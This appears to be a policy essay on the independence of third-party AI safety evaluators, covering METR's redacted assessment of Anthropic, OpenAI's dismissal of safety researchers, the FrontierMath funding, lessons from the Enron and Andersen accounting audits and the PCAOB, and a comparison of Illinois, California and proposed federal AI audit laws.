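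An evaluator can bargain for better terms. Reuters reported that both companies first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. METR was in a strong position to negotiate because it is well known and did not need the fee. SecureBio, which has a much narrower role, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

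### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed result so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its report on 5 November. The question matters for safety because models that help build their successors could lead to dangerous abilities sooner than anyone planned for.

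METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI itself probably caused much of the speedup, and found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months.

With access to scores from Anthropic's unreleased models, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Outsiders would have struggled to reach this conclusion. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that reading much harder to defend.

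Readers cannot check the rest of the report nearly as well. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, says that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, state whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

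Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence supported several plausible interpretations, so the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than it would like.

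Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

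The second reason is stronger than an ordinary claim to trade secrets. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing methods that help every developer speed up their work would add to the danger the report describes. But the company that decides what is too dangerous to publish also benefits commercially from keeping it secret, and the public cannot tell how much safety and commercial interest each influenced a particular redaction.

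METR has sometimes been able to reassure readers about such decisions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, it judged that the company's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked, so readers who trusted METR could trust the redactions too. In November 2026, METR instead had to warn readers how much information they were missing.

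The assessment began before Amodei's pledge, and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluations that followed, so it is a poor test of METR's October agreement. Under that agreement, Anthropic can redact only narrowly defined categories. The agreement will be tested harder if METR finds a serious risk whose explanation involves model architecture, which METR may not see at all.

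More detailed information from Anthropic also changed METR's view of several possible bottlenecks more than once. If Anthropic had stopped supplying information a few weeks earlier, METR might have published a different conclusion in good faith.

### Could a harsh report cost an evaluator its access?

For METR, V in the incentive model is mostly access, including the chance to study models that outsiders otherwise can't see. Its donors presumably value this access too, so losing it might eventually reduce donations.

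Access to a developer is harder to replace than a fee. An accountant who loses a client can earn the same money from another, but if Anthropic stopped giving METR access, no other company could show METR what was happening inside Anthropic.

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan heard from evaluators who worried about whether developers would give them access again, and she asked what they were "avoiding saying" to keep their access and contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Her account is second-hand and does not name the evaluators, some of whom may also have been worried about fees. But better evidence would be difficult to get, since an evaluator who softened a report to keep its access would be unlikely to admit it publicly.

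METR's record suggests that a harsh report does not always end the relationship. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the argument as a whole and said that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin its 11-week assessment, and in October it gave METR more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR after the Hugging Face investigation, which had brought OpenAI much unwelcome attention.

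The November assessment is weaker evidence of METR's independence. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and it is easier to publish a finding the company accepts than one it disputes. Still, the conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and the assessment came out shortly before a planned stock market listing.

METR may also have more protection than other evaluators. If Anthropic or OpenAI dropped it after a critical report, journalists and legislators would notice, and the company would have to explain why. A less famous group could fail to get a second contract without attracting much attention.

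The timing of several agreements adds to the pressure on evaluators. Anthropic will decide whether to give SecureBio more access after seeing its review. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, after its first six-week assessment, and METR has not yet agreed the scope of its second assessment at OpenAI. Starting with limited access is a sensible way for a company to learn whether it can trust an outsider with its secrets, but it also means that each evaluator writes its first report while the developer is still deciding how much to show it next. A developer could reduce this pressure by committing in advance to grant the later access whatever the first report concludes.

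### The OpenAI employees who worked with evaluators

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

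OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not punished anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employees who care about safety can still break legitimate confidentiality rules, and companies can enforce such rules selectively against their critics.

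In either case, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking freely with evaluators. Employees who are unsure what they may share now have a strong reason to say less, particularly when even the people OpenAI dismissed say they don't know exactly what they did wrong. The three researchers warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

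Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, but the agreements it announced six weeks later formally limited contact between Apollo and OpenAI's staff. Clear rules could protect employees who follow them, but the list of approved employees makes it harder for anyone else to approach an evaluator without the company finding out, and the person with the most damaging information may not be on it.

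All three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but the comparison does not depend on their testimony. A normal employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without first telling the company.

### When OpenAI's funding was secret

Money still matters, however. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%.

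The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped pay for the test. Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding until the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Many of the mathematicians apparently did not know that OpenAI was involved.

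Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's result was accurate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

The FrontierMath episode shows how much harm secrecy can add to a conflict of interest. Bond investors could correct for a rating agency's long relationship with a company, but people reading about o3 could not correct for OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, because the contract required Epoch AI to keep it secret. Epoch AI would have been more credible if it had taken the same money under a public contract. The episode does not show that OpenAI cheated, and it is not an example of a failed safety audit, since FrontierMath measured mathematical ability.

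### Why the companies want limits

Developers fear that an evaluator will take what it learns to a rival. This problem is more serious in AI than in many other industries because the same few groups examine several competing companies. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its researchers could not forget how one company trains its models when they visited another, even if they never intended to reveal anything.

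Theft by outsiders is another danger. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A small non-profit that holds secrets from several of the most valuable AI companies would still be an attractive target.

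These reasons justify some limits better than others. In OpenAI's summer pilot, evaluators used company devices that never left the building, and an escort stayed with them on site. Requiring company devices protects secrets without restricting what evaluators may study. An escort is harder to justify during interviews, because an employee might not criticise a manager while the escort is listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

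Trade secrets are also a better reason to withhold evidence from the public than from the evaluator. Another person familiar with past talks told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important for assessing a model's risks. Without that information, the evaluator may reach the wrong conclusion, whereas withholding it from the public makes the conclusion harder to check.

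An advantage of using the same evaluator at several companies is that it can notice when one has weaker safeguards than the rest. Banning evaluators from working for competitors would protect trade secrets but prevent this comparison. It would also make each evaluator much more dependent on one company for access.

### What the researchers' letter would add

The researchers who called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in a September letter wanted rules about ownership and payment. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, and several groups to receive the same access as a company's own safety staff. Jefferson Public Radio, apparently describing the same letter, reported more than 200 signatures.

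No agreement in the table fully meets these conditions. METR's October agreement with Anthropic comes closest, since Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can still remove some of the evidence. Full editorial control is easier to defend if it means that the evaluator alone writes the conclusions and can tell readers what the company removed. A right to publish anything would conflict with legitimate secrecy.

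Giving several groups the same access would let them check each other's conclusions, which disclosure alone cannot do. METR can tell the public that Anthropic hid important evidence, but nobody else outside the company can examine that evidence to judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. OpenAI has four evaluators, but each studies a different question, so none can check another's work.

As a kind of back-check, a second group with METR's access could review the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed. That would make no more of Anthropic's secrets public, but one more group would be able to leak them. Both groups might also be too cautious about criticizing the company if they hoped to return. The check would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic chose the second group.

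## Can rules and supervision make client-paid auditing reliable?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer's goodwill. Most of the AI audit laws of 2026 let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and rely on rules about the relationship to keep the auditor honest. American accountants have worked under such rules for decades. Every listed company must hire an outside firm to audit its accounts. In 2002, after one of these audit firms failed badly, Congress tightened the rules and created a public body to inspect auditors' work.

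### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was a Houston energy company that reported some of the highest revenues in the United States in 2000. It moved debts and losing investments into partnerships that it left out of its accounts, which made it look richer and safer than it was. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts every year.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly reviewing its own work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A month later Enron complained about Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen who had objected to some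 of its methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

Andersen's partners in Houston depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did, just as TÜV SÜD's Brazilian office depended on Vale. For the whole firm, Enron's fees seem too small to have been worth the risk, since they came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion.

Late in 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for years, and in December it went bankrupt. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

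Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on several AI audit laws, cites Andersen's collapse in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to show how much an auditor stakes on its reputation. Andersen did have that much to lose, but this did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts.

When Andersen audited Enron, large accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls, much as nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Deloitte approved Andersen's controls around the time Enron went bankrupt, though its review did not cover the Enron audit.

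### What Congress changed in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 left listed companies paying their auditors. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including the internal auditing that Andersen had done for Enron. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's board approves. In the incentive model, the ban lowers V, the value of keeping the client.

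The act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. A new partner has less reason to defend old decisions, but the firm still wants to keep the client and can do so for decades. The new inspection body later considered making companies change firms as well. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and the inspection body never adopted it.

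Another change moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. An executive who dislikes an auditor's questions can no longer simply replace the auditor, so p, the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, should fall. The directors also have good reason to want an honest audit, because they represent shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false.

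This reform would protect the public less well at an AI company, since most of the people a dangerous model might hurt own no shares in its developer. It would still be better than leaving the choice of evaluator to the managers who want to release the model. Under the White House accord, independent directors receive an evaluator's results but do not get to choose the evaluator.

The last major reform was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress set up to inspect auditors. Compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies, pay for it. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and study the files, which the firm must keep for seven years, but they do not redo the audits.

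The PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits listed companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), no other American regulator with inspection powers has that duty. The PCAOB publishes criticism of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. In September 2026, it expanded two earlier reports because of such failures (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives a firm a strong reason to fix problems, although its clients may be unaware of the weakness for a year.

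### What counts as a deficiency

The latest reports, which the PCAOB published in August 2026, show a large improvement. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency at each of the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
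| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence, not that the company's accounts were wrong. The equivalent in Gujarat would be finding that an auditor had not sampled a chimney properly, without learning how much dust it emitted. Inspectors also select most audits for review because those audits look risky, so the deficiency rate among all of a firm's audits is probably lower.

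A clean inspection result does not prove that the accounts were right. An auditor can collect all the evidence and then accept a doubtful interpretation of it, as TÜV SÜD did at Brumadinho. Inspectors who mainly ask whether an auditor has enough evidence may miss this problem.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) similarly notes that inspection reports are not a full assessment of a firm. The center represents the accounting firms, so it has an interest in playing down bad results, but the caution applies equally to good results.

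### Better audits or more lenient inspectors?

Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025, 256 in all, and found serious deficiencies in about 20, or 8%. According to a calculation on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, chance alone would produce such a large fall from the year before about once in 14,000 times. If the deficiency rate had kept falling as it had since 2022, it would have been about 17%.

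Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But all four firms improved at once, and the PCAOB has not explained why, although it published a study of the previous year's smaller improvement. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. A firm can challenge its draft inspection report, and the board can then remove findings. The PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which might mean the board spent longer on some firms' objections. The article acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

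Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* objects that the new board members took office in 2026, after the 2025 inspections. They could not have told inspectors to look less closely, though they could have changed the reports afterwards.

The deficiency rate is also a poor measure of whether auditing is improving over time, because part of its rise and fall probably reflects how strict the inspectors were. The four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and rose to 26% in 2022. A new chair with a tougher approach took over in January 2022. The pandemic may have made audits worse, but four very large firms are unlikely to have changed their work so quickly in both directions.

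The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. One large law firm told accounting firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge the PCAOB's findings. Industry fees protected neither the PCAOB nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from politicians.

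Punishment has declined as well. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. The average was less than $500,000 per case, about a hundredth of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000. A fine that size could be serious for the individuals and small firms in some of these cases, but it would hardly matter to one of the four largest firms.

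### Did inspections improve audits?

Before these cuts, researchers had found fairly good evidence that PCAOB inspections improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments would not allow inspections. All of them audited companies listed in the United States. The auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

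*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded to the inspections. The inspections began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Once a company's auditor came under the new system, the company's share price responded more strongly to news about its profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

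Both studies use indirect measures, and neither shows how many frauds the inspections prevented. But they support the tentative finding from Gujarat that back-checks make auditors more careful even when the client chooses and pays them.

Inspection also drove some auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed. Their exit was good for investors because companies still had plenty of other auditors to choose from. There are fewer AI auditors, so strict supervision might leave hardly any.

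The auditors of brokerage firms still do poorly. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. The PCAOB has no permanent inspection programme for these auditors yet, but its chair hopes to start one by early 2027. Inspection without much risk of public criticism or punishment may achieve little, though many of these auditors are also small and may lack the staff to do better.

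Auditors can cheat on inspections, too. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees who helped it obtain secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed those audits and improved the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI audits would be vulnerable to the same kind of cheating because few people have the right skills, so auditors and their inspectors would often be former colleagues.

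### What the state AI laws require

Illinois has the first state law that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and audits begin in 2028. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. California's and New York's earlier safety laws only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

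The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with two California laws and with the two kinds of audit in a bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). California's governor signed both state laws in September 2026, and the table uses the versions from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

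| Measure | Who chooses and pays | Main independence rules | Who receives the findings | Who checks the auditor | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Neither has a financial interest in the other; fee cannot depend on the result | Developer; the public and the state get a redacted report | No one | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
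| California SB 813 (voluntary) | Developer | No control by the developer; market-rate fee that cannot depend on the result | Developer; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | State agency that approves auditors | Auditor: loss of approval |
| California AB 1405 | Audited company | No interest that would impair judgement; no job-seeking with the client during the audit | Audited company | Same agency, which can investigate complaints | Auditor: removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
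| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | Developer | Same as Illinois | Developer; the regulator gets the full report, the public a redacted one | No one | Developer: up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed auditor | Developer, under funding rules the regulator would write | Regulator must find the auditor independent of the AI industry | Regulator and developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted report | Regulator | Developer: up to $1 million a day; auditor: loss of licence |

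All of these measures let the audited company choose its auditor, and none gives the choice to independent directors. The Illinois law does not clearly ban auditors from consulting for the companies they audit. A fixed consulting fee might not count as a "financial interest", so an auditor could earn more from advice than from the audit, as Andersen did at Enron.

In Illinois the auditor mainly judges whether a developer has followed the law and its own published safety plan. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer sets its own thresholds, so it could pass the audit by following a weak plan. The law also requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist in accounting but are largely missing for frontier AI.

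State officials may never see the unredacted report, because the law gives no state body an explicit right to it (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must keep a full copy for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards, and the attorney general could try to obtain that copy through a lawsuit. Otherwise, the state has to rely on a version that the audited company has redacted.

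The law also makes it harder to check the auditor's work later, because it lets a developer, for security reasons, stop its auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing documents. An accounting firm has to keep its files so that inspectors can see what it did, but an AI auditor in Illinois might have almost nothing to show them. The state could solve this by making the developer store the auditor's files on site, where an inspector could read them without secrets leaving the building.

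Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law. It could use the same fee to pay for back-checks, but it has not assigned anyone to do them.

### California regulates the auditors first

California's governor signed a rewritten version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers had reported in July that the bill had failed. The signed law omits the early version's protection from lawsuits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

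A state agency has until 2028 to decide what qualifies a private body as an independent verification organisation (IVO). It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

AB 1405 is stricter. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate. But the auditor gives its report to the audited company, whose managers are unlikely to complain about leniency. The system therefore helps only if someone outside the audit finds out about the misconduct.

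An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law, according to its official digest, bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor could still go easy on a developer in the hope of a job offer soon after the audit ends. The 2002 accounting reforms included a one-year ban that applies when a member of the audit team moves into a senior finance job at the client.

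California has therefore begun to regulate AI auditors before making frontier developers hire them. This order makes some sense, because compulsory audits by unqualified auditors could mislead the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how California should carry out its main AI safety law, also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

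That report shows how small the field is. Its contributors and advisers include someone from Transluce, which evaluates OpenAI's models, someone who has since joined the California office that handles emergencies, and another who has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, has moved to OpenAI. None of this suggests that their advice was biased, but strict limits on moving between jobs would affect many of the people who know most about AI auditing.

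Connecticut's legislature passed its IVO pilot twice in spring 2026. The first act would have started the pilot in July 2027, according to BABL AI (2026), and the second moved the start to October. Fathom says researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. They could learn much more if the state funded them to repeat some of the audits. Otherwise, they may learn whether companies liked the pilot but not whether the audit reports were accurate.

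### The FRONTIER Act and the European code

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the accounting reforms. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the House referred the bill to two committees. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

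A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. One that had spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months and would have to judge both whether the developer had followed its own plan and whether its safety measures were good enough.

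The IVO would send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes after reading it or keep it secret from officials. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

The regulator could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which amounts to a back-check. But the bill does not require a different IVO to do the new assessment, or stop the developer from choosing the IVO. An IVO that repeats its own work is unlikely to report that it was wrong the first time.

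An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. Victims could sue it only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. In the incentive model, these limits on lawsuits lower L, the auditor's loss when someone exposes a false pass. They would make little difference to a small non-profit's incentive to be careful, because it could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, and it might refuse the work without them. A large consulting company could pay a great deal, so the bill would remove much of its reason to be careful.

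The bill defines an acceptable risk as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a risk meets that definition, which would make it hard for the regulator to prove that either had been too lenient. Congress's auditing arm would report each year on how independent the IVOs were. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules on AI developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one of the laws targeted.

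In Europe, the nearest equivalent is a code of practice that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. CSET notes that the code is voluntary. Companies that sign must have independent evaluators test their models, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. They can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already meets the code, or if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are so scarce, but it could also let a company escape outside testing because its low fees or unattractive terms put evaluators off. A public list of willing evaluators would make that excuse harder to use.

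### Does checking auditors take fewer experts than inspecting directly?

The main objection to client-paid auditing under public supervision is that a government needs skilled experts to tell a careful AI auditor from a lenient one, and if it has them, it could send them straight to the developer and do without the auditor. This objection favours proposals such as Gottheimer's, in which a federal agency would test the models itself.

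Supporters of supervised auditing can reply that checking a sample of audits takes far fewer people than doing them all. This is clearly true in accounting, where the PCAOB spent about $400 million a year before the recent cuts, while listed companies paid their auditors more than $10 billion.

The saving is smaller when there are only a few developers. Suppose six developers must have an IVO, resulting in 12 reports a year, and each report takes ten specialists three months. A government that did all the work itself would need 30 full-time specialists. With ten, it could repeat the work for four of the 12 reports.

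Whether four repeats would be enough depends on what the IVO stands to lose. Suppose it has three clients worth $10 million each, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing one of them by 50 percentage points. The expected cost of an honest unfavourable report is $5 million. If a false pass is exposed, the IVO loses its licence and all three clients, or $30 million. Honesty is therefore cheaper if the chance of exposure is above one in six. If the government's team recognises half of all false passes, it must repeat one report in three, or four in total, the most it can manage.

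Supervision in this example needs a third as many experts as direct inspection, so the reply is right about the numbers. But the ten experts would have to include a biologist, a cybersecurity expert and every other kind of specialist the auditors use, and the government would struggle to hire even the first few. They would also have to be good at spotting leniency. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to design AI evaluations that measure what assessors intend. If the team recognised only one false pass in six, it would have to repeat every report, so it might as well do the audits itself.

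The calculation also assumes that the regulator would take away a careless IVO's licence. If only two or three IVOs existed, the regulator might spare one, as governments have spared large accounting firms. An IVO that expected to be spared would have much less than $30 million at risk.
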